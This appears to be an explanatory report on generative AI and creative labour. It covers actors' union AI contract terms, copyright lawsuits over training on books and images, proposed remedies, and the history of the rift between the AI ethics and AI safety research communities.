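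A studio that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain. The studios have also declared that they do not intend to put one in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film compared with both a live performer and a digital replica. If a studio argued that a stunt was too dangerous for anyone to perform, the union could reply that a digital replica of a stunt performer would be just as safe and would give a member pay and a right to refuse.

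If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed what a human performer would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. A month's delay can be expensive for a production that has already booked its crew and stages.

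But the contract does not define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide whether saving money counts. The promise is also a statement of the studios' intent, which is weaker than a ban.

The promise may have another gap, because it covers human roles and Norwood plays an AI in *Misaligned*. If a studio bound by the contract made the film, it could argue that the promise didn't apply. Crabtree-Ireland himself says producers cite synthetic characters as one reason for wanting to use synthetics.

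The union had wanted a simpler deterrent, which people in Hollywood called the "Tilly tax". Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026) reported the idea during the negotiations. A studio using a synthetic performer would have paid into a union fund what it would have paid a member for the role. Ten days at the daily minimum of $1,283 would have come to $12,830, so the studio would have saved nothing on wages. Two studio sources told TheWrap it was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

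Under the rule they agreed on instead, a studio's expected cost depends on its risk of losing in arbitration. If a studio thinks it has a one-in-four chance of paying $30,000 in damages, the expected cost is $7,500, and using the synthetic performer may look like a bargain. At even odds, the expected cost is $15,000, which is more than the tax. Crabtree-Ireland argues that uncertainty deters studios. That is plausible while nobody knows how arbitrators will rule, but the first few decisions will remove much of the uncertainty.

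### What critics in the union say

SAG-AFTRA's members ratified the contract on June 4, 2026, with 91.42% of votes in favour, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). Dalton reported that only about 19% of eligible members voted, so roughly one in six eligible members voted for it. This is weak evidence that most members are satisfied with the AI terms, especially as the vote also covered pay and pensions, though those who didn't vote weren't necessarily opposed.

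*SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some members have warned that studios will face little constraint in using AI performers, and have argued for tighter limits. If studios start casting AI performers, the union can bargain and go to arbitration but can't strike over the issue until 2030. Some members also thought it was a mistake to accept a four-year contract when AI is changing so fast.

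This last objection is strong. In the four years before the contract began, generated video went from almost unusable clips to short scenes with dialogue. The studios can wait until synthetics are good enough to replace supporting actors, and the union will then have to rely on an undefined phrase. SAG-AFTRA says in its members' magazine that the studios asked for the extra year and that it agreed only after they made it worthwhile. The contract raises minimum pay by 3% a year, and the two sides agreed to merge the union's two pension plans.

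### Commercials, video games and animation

Commercials have a separate contract, which runs until March 2028, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). TheWrap reports that the union expects a "Tilly tax" to discourage the use of synthetic performers in commercials, even though the film studios rejected such a tax.

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, after more than 18 months of talks with ten companies. ABC News' *Hollywood's video game actors want to avoid a strike* reported before the strike that Sarah Elmaleh, chair of the union's negotiating committee, feared performers' work would become "grist for the mill that displaces us". A game may need new lines for years after its release, and a company with a replica of an actor's voice can generate them without calling the actor back to the studio.

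The contract that members approved in July 2025 requires informed consent for replicas. It also lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, so a company can't then use their replicas to produce new material. These terms help actors whose voices players know more than they help people who voice minor characters, such as shopkeepers and passing soldiers, because a company can often give those characters a generic voice.

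Animation has had rules for generic voices since 2024. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024), producers must notify the union and bargain whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of an actor. They must also get an actor's consent before using the actor's name in a prompt to generate a voice. The live-action rule on such prompts applies only if they also mention a major facial feature, so it would be little use to voice actors. A 2025 agreement between SAG-AFTRA and the children's channel Nickelodeon added residuals for actors whose performances are translated into other languages with AI. As with films, the original actor receives these residuals and the local dubbing actor gets nothing.

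In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA members approved new four-year animation contracts with about 94.5% of the vote (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The main television agreement adopts the AI improvements from the 2026 film contract and keeps the terms written for voice actors (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*).

### Equity and digital scanning

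In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity held an indicative ballot, which tests opinion without authorising industrial action. Nearly all the film and television members who voted said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to press producers for AI protections.

Joint refusal matters because the right to withhold consent does little for someone who can't afford to use it. A producer can replace one extra who refuses a scan, but if all the extras refuse, the producer has to negotiate or do without scans.

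In November 2026 Equity announced terms with Pact, the trade body for independent British producers. Contracts would make clear that an actor's permission covers a replica for one project, and producers could no longer obtain "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). An actor scanned for a period drama could refuse to let the producer use the replica in its next film, or ask for another fee.

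Equity described the AI protections in the Pact offer as the first collective ones in British film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). However, its Welsh members had earlier backed a deal on pay and AI for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reported that nearly 8,000 members could vote on the Pact offer until November 30 and that Equity recommended accepting it. The offer would also raise specified minimum fees on films with budgets above £50 million by 24.1% over three years.

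## Training on creative work without consent or payment

The companies that built image and text generators collected the work of illustrators and novelists, mostly without asking. They did not need these artists to cooperate, whereas actors can bargain over digital replicas partly because studios need them on set. Many artists would resent the use of their work without permission even if they had never lost a client.

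### Three complaints

Artists who say that AI companies stole their work may mean that a company used it without permission, didn't pay for it, or used it to build a product that now competes with them. Often all three are true, but each can be true without the others.

If a stock agency trained an image generator only on pictures whose photographers had agreed and been paid, the photographers' only complaint would be competition. But competition may be what puts them out of work, since a generator trained with permission could take sales from human sellers just as easily as the AI images on the stock platform described earlier.

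Suppose a poet died in 1990, and a developer copies her poems without permission but later pays her heirs a fair fee. The poet can no longer lose income from sales. Living poets might lose readers to a model's imitations of her work, but they would lose just as many if the heirs had agreed in advance.

Lack of payment can also be the only problem. A photographer may agree to a contract that lets her agency keep the whole fee when it licenses her street scenes to a company whose software detects potholes. She loses no clients to the software, but she isn't paid for the use of her photos.

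### Is it wrong if nobody loses money?

Many artists think unlicensed training is wrong whether or not it costs anyone income. Their argument has four premises:

1. People who make a work are entitled to decide how others use it, with some exceptions.
2. A developer that trains on a work copies all of it and profits from what its maker put into it.
3. None of the accepted exceptions, such as quotation, parody or scholarship, covers this use.
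4. The developer did not have permission.

If all four are true, the developer has wronged the maker even if she loses no commissions, just as a man who takes his neighbour's kayak out while she is away has wronged her even if he returns it clean. The comparison is imperfect because she could not have used the kayak while he had it, whereas copying a novel leaves the original in place. Accepting the first premise requires believing that control over a work matters in itself, as most people believe control over their own face and voice does.

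The second premise fits the facts of *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had downloaded whole books from "shadow libraries", which offer pirated copies for free. *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes one employee who called books the "best resources we can think of" for training.

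OpenAI and Microsoft reply that their models "learn" from works instead of reproducing them, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). A novelist who reads a thousand thrillers also learns from them, and owes their authors only the price of the books.

This reply fails if it means that no copying takes place, because a developer has to copy a book to train a model on it. It is stronger if it means that the copy is a step towards something harmless. To make library books searchable, Google scanned millions of them without their authors' permission, and American courts allowed it. The dispute is then about the third premise, which people will accept if they think training resembles filming a novel without buying the rights, and reject if they think it resembles indexing. Pointing out that a model can write far more thrillers than a human reader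 can doesn't help, because that is a complaint about competition.

Another reply is that nobody owns a style. In October 2026 three companies made a version of this argument against EVOX Productions, which is suing over about 104,000 of its car photographs. They argue that their generators' pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). Illustrators may imitate each other's watercolours, so it is hard to condemn a generated picture just for being an imitation. But an illustrator who accepts that anyone may paint like her can still object to a company copying 500 of her pictures to make her style easy to imitate.

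The argument is most convincing for pirated books, because the developer did not even pay the cover price. It is weaker for a picture that an artist posted publicly, because she had already given up some control over it. Evidence that artists' incomes have not fallen does not refute the argument in either case.

### Fair use and market dilution

American copyright law protects markets more than it protects control for its own sake. Copying a protected work without permission is generally illegal, but a defendant can plead fair use, which judges assess by weighing four factors. Judge Vince Chhabria applied them to Meta in June 2025, and the U.S. Copyright Office summarises the findings in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

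| Factor | Finding in *Kadrey* |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial | Favours Meta, because training a model is very different from reading a book, though Meta expects to profit |
| Nature of the copied work | Favours the authors, but with little weight |
| Amount copied | Favours Meta, because training works better with whole books |
| Effect on the market for the work | Favours Meta, because the authors had too little evidence of harm |

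The fourth factor usually matters most. Copyright is meant to give people a reason to create, and they have less reason if someone else's copying takes their sales.

Chhabria considered several ways in which training could harm the market for the authors' books. People might not buy a novel that Llama could reproduce on request, but Llama could not produce enough of the authors' text to matter. The authors also said they had lost the chance to sell Meta a licence. Chhabria rejected this argument because the law does not entitle them to that market. Counting the lost fee as harm would be circular, since an author has lost a fee only if Meta needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in a brief for another case that "robust" licensing markets for training exist and that harm to them should count.

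Chhabria was much more receptive to market dilution, the theory that a model can harm the market for a book by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies a sentence. He expected Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson to keep its readers, but thought lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some. Typical romance and spy novels also seemed vulnerable to him. Memoirs seemed safer, because people read them out of interest in the author.

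Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless books in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

Dilution is hard to measure. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 copies a year, and AI-written romances cut that to 8,000. None of the 2,000 lost sales counts under Alsup's approach, and though they might under Chhabria's, a court should still ask how many the copying caused. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books would have written slightly duller romances and reduced her sales by 1,500, the unlicensed training accounts for the other 500. If that model would have reduced her sales by all 2,000, the unlicensed training made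 no difference. As licensed models improve, dilution will become harder to prove, even if novelists keep losing readers.

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost because they barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it, while Meta had data showing that Llama's release had not affected their sales. According to Mass Law Blog, future plaintiffs will have to show that the defendant's own model can write full-length works in their genre, that these works reach the market in large numbers, and that readers choose them over the plaintiffs' books. The stock-image studies come closer to this proof than anything novelists have, but they cover AI images in general rather than one company's model.

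Other judges don't have to follow Chhabria, and the dilution theory has strong critics. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that at least 44 of the 56 outside briefs in the OpenAI case discuss it. The Authors Alliance, a writers' group that Kang writes for and that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*, its author has no right to keep those romances off the market. On the other side, entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists "more worried" about being replaced on Amazon.

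A court could penalise unlicensed copying without giving novelists a general right to be free of competition. The critics are right that a human writer who learned from *Bridgerton* would be free to compete with it, but she would not have needed to make an unlicensed copy first.

### Where the cases stand

AI companies had faced 138 copyright suits in the United States by August 29, 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026). Few had led to a decision on fair use. In July, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed only three: *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

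Ross trained a legal search tool on editorial notes from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Madigan (2026) reports in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that a federal appeals court rejected Ross's fair-use defence on September 29, 2026. The ruling helps artists less than it might seem to, because Ross's tool did not generate text and did the same job as Westlaw, while an image generator can do many things that an illustrator's portfolio can't.

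The fair-use ruling in *Kadrey* still stands. The authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal it early, but Contreras lists no such appeal. According to Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, their remaining claim is that Meta shared pirated books with other users while downloading them. Chhabria has set a related suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media for trial on May 3, 2027, and a hearing in February could end some of the claims sooner (PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026)).

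The newspaper cases may produce the next major ruling. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI. In April 2025 these and similar suits went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by late November. The publishers say the case involves 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

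Illustrators will have to wait longer. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the court will hear arguments on September 29, 2027, about whether the case can cover other artists and whether to decide it without a trial. There is no trial date, and an illustrator who lost her clients in early 2023 may well have changed careers by the hearing.

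In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images mostly lost its case against Stability AI. During the 2025 trial, it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November, the High Court ruled that the Stable Diffusion model is not itself an illegal copy of Getty's photographs, since it does not store them. The judge later let Getty appeal on this point. Getty did win a narrow trademark claim over generated images bearing its watermark. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that developers can't pass this kind of liability on to their users.

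### What $3,000 a book is worth

*Bartz* has brought authors more money than any other AI training case. Alsup held that Anthropic could legally train on books but had wrongly obtained millions of them from pirate sites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books and pays about $3,000 for each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books.

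The novelist who earned $12,000 a year from copywriting until her clients switched to ChatGPT would get $1,500 before lawyers' fees if one of her novels is on the list and she splits the money equally with her publisher. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first instalment, expected in late November 2026, is about 70% of each award. She would receive about $1,050 then and the remaining $450 after Anthropic's final payment into the fund. The one-time award equals about six weeks of her copywriting income.

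The settlement pays for eligible books, regardless of how much income a writer has lost to AI. An author with ten eligible novels would get $15,000 on the same terms, while a full-time copywriter who has lost every client but never published a book gets nothing. The settlement also excludes most of the more than 7 million pirated copies that Anthropic kept, partly because many were duplicates and partly because authors had to have registered their copyright in the United States in time.

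The money compensates for piracy, and other developers may not have to pay anything similar. If Anthropic had bought a second-hand copy of each listed book for $10 and scanned it, it would have spent less than $5 million. Under Alsup's ruling, it could then have trained on the scans without paying the authors.

### Would any remedy bring the work back?

A fair-use ruling against a developer would not normally force its generator off the market. Chhabria points out that the developer will often just have to pay for a licence. Artists and politicians have also proposed remedies that don't depend on the courts.

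| Remedy | Does the maker control the use? | Does she get paid? | Does it restore lost work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | No | No, but it helps her make a claim | No |
| Opt-out | Partly, for future models | No | Rarely |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Levy | No | Yes | Only if the money pays for new work |

Disclosure of training data matters because an artist can't demand payment for a use she doesn't know about. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge said this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Labels on AI output, a separate kind of disclosure, might save some jobs where customers prefer human work.

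Under an opt-out rule, such as the one the European Union adopted in 2019, developers may use a work unless its owner objects. An objection does not affect models that already exist, and it is easy to ignore. Websites commonly use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors not to copy certain material, but Kang quotes a ruling in the OpenAI litigation that such instructions are "merely requests". Even a perfect opt-out would do little for an illustrator's income unless clients wanted imitations of her work in particular, because a generator can learn to draw the same subjects from other people's work.

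Licences can provide for both consent and payment, but they can be difficult to arrange. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences for books. Meta then found in negotiations that individual authors usually held the rights, and that no organisation could license them collectively. Chhabria thinks companies will find a way to license work if they have to. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency, the Human Consent Foundation and the actor Cate Blanchett also argue in a joint brief that training licences are workable.

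Licence fees are unlikely to make AI expensive enough to bring clients back. If licences added $1 billion to the cost of a generator that made 10 billion pictures, each picture would cost ten cents more. A magazine that has stopped paying an illustrator $600 would hardly notice the difference. A licence could instead forbid the generator to imitate an artist by name, which would help the few artists whose style clients ask for.

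A levy is a compulsory charge on AI companies, and a collecting society would share the proceeds among creative workers. Many European countries already have levies on copying devices and blank media. Under a levy, artists can't refuse to let a company use their work, but they don't have to negotiate with the company or prove that it copied them. Meta estimated that generative AI would bring it $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025. A 5% levy on that would raise $100 million to $150 million, or $100 to $150 each for a million people. Meta also forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. If that proves right, the same levy would pay each of them an average of $2,300 to $7,000 a year.

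Such a levy would still be payment for the use of past work if the society shared it according to whose pictures were in the training data. The society could instead use it to commission new books, illustrations and plays. That would create paid work, including for copywriters and young artists who had nothing in the training data, but people whose work the companies used might receive nothing for it.

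## How the AI ethics and AI safety communities came apart

Artists who object to unlicensed training found early allies in AI ethics. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) included "artists seeing their work stolen for corporate profit" among the people who should have a say in how companies build AI. They were replying to an open letter that warned of the dangers of more powerful systems but did not mention artists or the use of their work. Researchers had been having this dispute for years, and the exchange made it public.

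### Separate beginnings

AI safety grew out of the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a future AI far more capable than people would do if its designers gave it the wrong goal. In the best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to make more of them, and humanity dies out.

AI ethics began with concern about systems already in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) says the field gained momentum once automated systems began to do visible, documented harm. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, FAccT and AIES, began the same year.

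The linguist Emily Bender objects to calling the quarrel a "schism". In a July 2023 blog post, excerpted by OODA Loop, she says the word implies that a single group broke apart, which she calls ahistorical. The record supports her. The two groups had different founding texts and methods from the start, and by 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were already publishing on how to bridge their concerns. Relations between the groups did get much worse after 2020.

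Bender's post also contrasts "fantasies" about AI going rogue with "actual harms". That is a claim about which dangers are real, and the history of the two groups can't show whether it is correct.

### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

In late 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Bender and others. The paper argues that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text without understanding what they mean, much as a parrot repeats sounds. It also warns about the energy that large models use, training datasets too big for anyone to check, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding.

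Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She left that December. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper came out in March 2021. The September 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, accepts Gebru's account and calls the episode "a signal moment" for people who worried that AI companies were removing their own safeguards.

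The episode also soured feelings towards AI safety. Bristow and colleagues report that some companies that penalised employees for raising present harms now invest in safety research, or at least pay lip service to it. A researcher who lost a job for warning about present harms may suspect that companies find safety warnings easier to accept. Some safety researchers say they too have suffered socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith.

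By August 2022, the division was familiar enough to be covered for a general audience. In the Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) described ethics researchers who study privacy and bias, such as lower credit limits for women than for equally qualified men. According to Piper, alignment researchers worry that people will lose the ability to oversee AI as it becomes more powerful. The headline called the factions "deeply divided", though Piper noted that they often work on similar problems.

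That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, gave a talk about the field. He said that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had learned that the two communities "despise each other". He compared them to the People's Front of Judea and the Judean People's Front, rival groups with almost identical aims in a Monty Python film.

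Safety researchers also disagreed among themselves. Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment* distinguishes an "Orthodox" branch from a "Reform" branch. In his account, the Orthodox tend to think that a few elite engineers will decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and they consider problems such as climate change and the future of American democracy insignificant by comparison. Aaronson thinks the Reform branch includes a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. Critics who accuse AI safety of ignoring the present are often describing the Orthodox branch.

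### The letters of 2023

The open letter of March 2023 was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it eventually collected 31,810 signatures. Its questions included whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us.

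The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* first in its list of supporting research, but Gebru and her co-authors criticized the letter in a reply. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" made software sound responsible for what its makers do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate.

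They also said the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI, which is an overstatement, because it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs and called for liability when AI causes harm. But it did not mention training on unlicensed work or the badly paid workers who filter AI output. The proposed pause would not have helped an illustrator whose clients were already using Midjourney, because it applied only to training more powerful systems.

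The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said that it was deeply concerned about present harms, including AI's effect on labour, and that it had supported laws against some of them, such as the European Union's AI Act. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. In response to the charge of hype, it said it assumed that AI as capable as the best humans is possible, but acknowledged that it might be wrong.

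Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that benefit the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell added.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the chance of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind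 and Anthropic.

The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that governments and companies had to deal with immediate risks as well, but most people saw only the one-sentence statement, which didn't mention those risks. Its brevity made it easier for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign, but also made it easy to criticise. An artist could reasonably wonder why the heads of companies that had trained models on her pictures were warning about extinction and not offering to pay her.

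### From the letters to their authors' beliefs

The quarrel then turned to the beliefs behind AI safety. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by extending their lives indefinitely, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute, DAIR, the paper explains why companies came to pursue human-level AI and argues that the ideas behind this goal have roots in eugenics, the movement to improve humanity through selective breeding.

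If this history is right, people who want to build such AI quickly and people who fear it have more in common than they seem to. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces both "boosters and doomers" to the same bundle. Torres therefore distrusts even safety researchers who want to slow AI down, and expects them to join the race to build it as soon as they believe they can control the result.

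Critics of the TESCREAL label think it groups together people with very different beliefs. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the bundle a loosely connected group of beliefs and asks whether the label is informative. Someone can worry about losing control of AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Torres accepts that not everyone who holds one of the beliefs belongs to the movement, and Bristow and colleagues note that the movement's critics are unsure how many AI developers belong to it.

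In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. Hinton had said that being replaced by smarter machines was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but added that the latter were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström says Gebru and Torres left out the second part. He concedes part of their case, since the heads of the leading labs endorse safety while racing to build more powerful systems.

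The TESCREAL paper may help explain why some wealthy people pay for safety research and why some companies want to build human-level AI. It can't show that such AI would be safe, because a warning may be correct even if whoever first gave it had repugnant beliefs. Häggström now thinks safety advocates should rely less on longtermism in public. Advocates don't need to persuade anyone to care about people thousands of years from now if AI might kill people alive today.

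In 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "fight Big Tech's hype". They treat predictions of doom as part of that hype. Bender puts quotation marks around "artificial intelligence" and calls chatbots "text extrusion machines", according to AI Humanist's *Emily Bender five ways to resist AI*.

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future. In a lecture the following month, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to speak up about exploitative labour practices and to resist calls to use AI in their teaching.

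Not all critics of the industry still find the parrot comparison useful. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* describes being "kind of done" with it for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only producing text. The remark led to a public exchange with Bender on Bluesky, in which the writer thought the two were mostly talking past each other. Meanwhile, the Future of Life Institute gathered wider coalitions behind new statements in 2025 and 2026.

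### What each side says about the other

Bristow and colleagues describe and dispute the stereotypes people use in this argument. They withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which suggests how heated the argument had become.

| | AI ethics, according to the stereotype | AI safety, according to the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Bias, inequality and mistreatment of workers | Human extinction |
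| Source of the problem | Society | Technology |
| View of recent AI progress | Mostly hype | As important as enthusiasts claim |
| Developers' power over the outcome | Large, so they are responsible | Limited by competition and geopolitics |

The most common charge against AI safety is that it is science fiction. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, called the existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called it "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. Häggström replies that a moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses the risk only because it sounds like science fiction, but plenty of science fiction never comes true, so safety researchers still have to show that their scenario is likely. They complain that critics dismiss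 their arguments with insults such as "pseudo-religious" instead of finding the mistake in them.

The charge that talk of extinction is hype combines a claim about companies' motives with a claim about what AI can do. Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies can benefit from such talk. It makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff, and it can lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Companies could benefit in these ways even if the danger is real.

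The claim about capabilities has held up less well. Critics have called language models "spicy autocorrect", yet in the blind test of literary imitations, expert readers preferred a specially trained model's prose to that of human writers. A copywriter's client usually doesn't care whether the software understands the product it describes. People who campaign against job losses have a reason to avoid saying that generative AI doesn't work. They can say that it works badly and still takes jobs because it is so cheap. This is often true, but the argument gets weaker as the output improves.

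Critics also describe the AI safety community as a narrow elite, made up largely of highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds. Bender has written that such people are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". Their backgrounds don't prove them wrong about extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike, but could well affect which other problems they notice. For example, a group of salaried researchers may not think to ask what happens to freelancers.

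Some safety researchers, in turn, regard the problems of AI ethics as small. Bristow and colleagues compare this view to complaining about rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. The comparison works only if a catastrophe is coming and work on present harms hinders efforts to avert it. People in AI ethics answer that a harm can be existential for a particular person or community. Having to give up writing could be such a harm for a novelist, even if humanity survives.

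Critics also say that AI ethics is technically weak, because an engineer may not know what to change in a model to meet a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity". Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It is sometimes true, but many of the field's proposals aren't addressed to engineers. A law requiring companies to publish their training data, for example, is specific, and a regulator can enforce it without any change to how the model works.

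Technical methods also have weaknesses. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in both fields and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, many of them technical researchers, said that common tests reduce harm to a number that may not measure it. One complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The technical researchers in the survey nonetheless valued studies of human subjects less than others did, and collaborated across disciplines less often. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so the gap may be wider elsewhere. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) similarly criticizes tests that treat a model as an isolated predictor and ignore the people and institutions around it.

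Finally, some people on the safety side see AI ethics as politics. Häggström suggests that many ethicists interpret every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so find it hard to grasp a danger that would kill everyone equally. He admits this is speculation. His suggestion has the same weakness as the TESCREAL critique, because it offers a reason why opponents might hold a belief without showing that the belief is wrong.

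Häggström expected to find the AI ethics and AI safety communities equally keen to silence each other, but found that calls for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. His reading of the literature was informal, and he is not neutral. People in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. If they are right that they also have less money and political influence, the imbalance is easy to explain, because people who already have a government's attention have little need to ask anyone else to be quiet.

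### Who works with whom

Open letters and insults come from the most committed people, so they may exaggerate the division among ordinary researchers. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division by studying who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, searched for 216 terms typical of safety or ethics, and had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers to analyse.

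Their figure of 83.1% for collaborations within one community apparently covers only specialists, meaning authors who used terms from just one list. For every 100 collaborations between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, there were about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors, so 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, were within one community. The separation between specialists is real, because if they had picked partners at random from the whole group, only about half of their collaborations would have been within one community.

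But the specialists are a minority of the authors Roytburg and Miller analysed. Of the 4,564 with at least two papers, 2,328 (51%) count as mixed because they used terms from both lists. An author with nine papers on reward hacking and one on biased hiring software is mixed. Authors are more likely to be mixed the more papers they write. About 9% of authors with only one paper are mixed. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of containing terms from both lists, an author with seven papers would have a better-than-even chance of being mixed.

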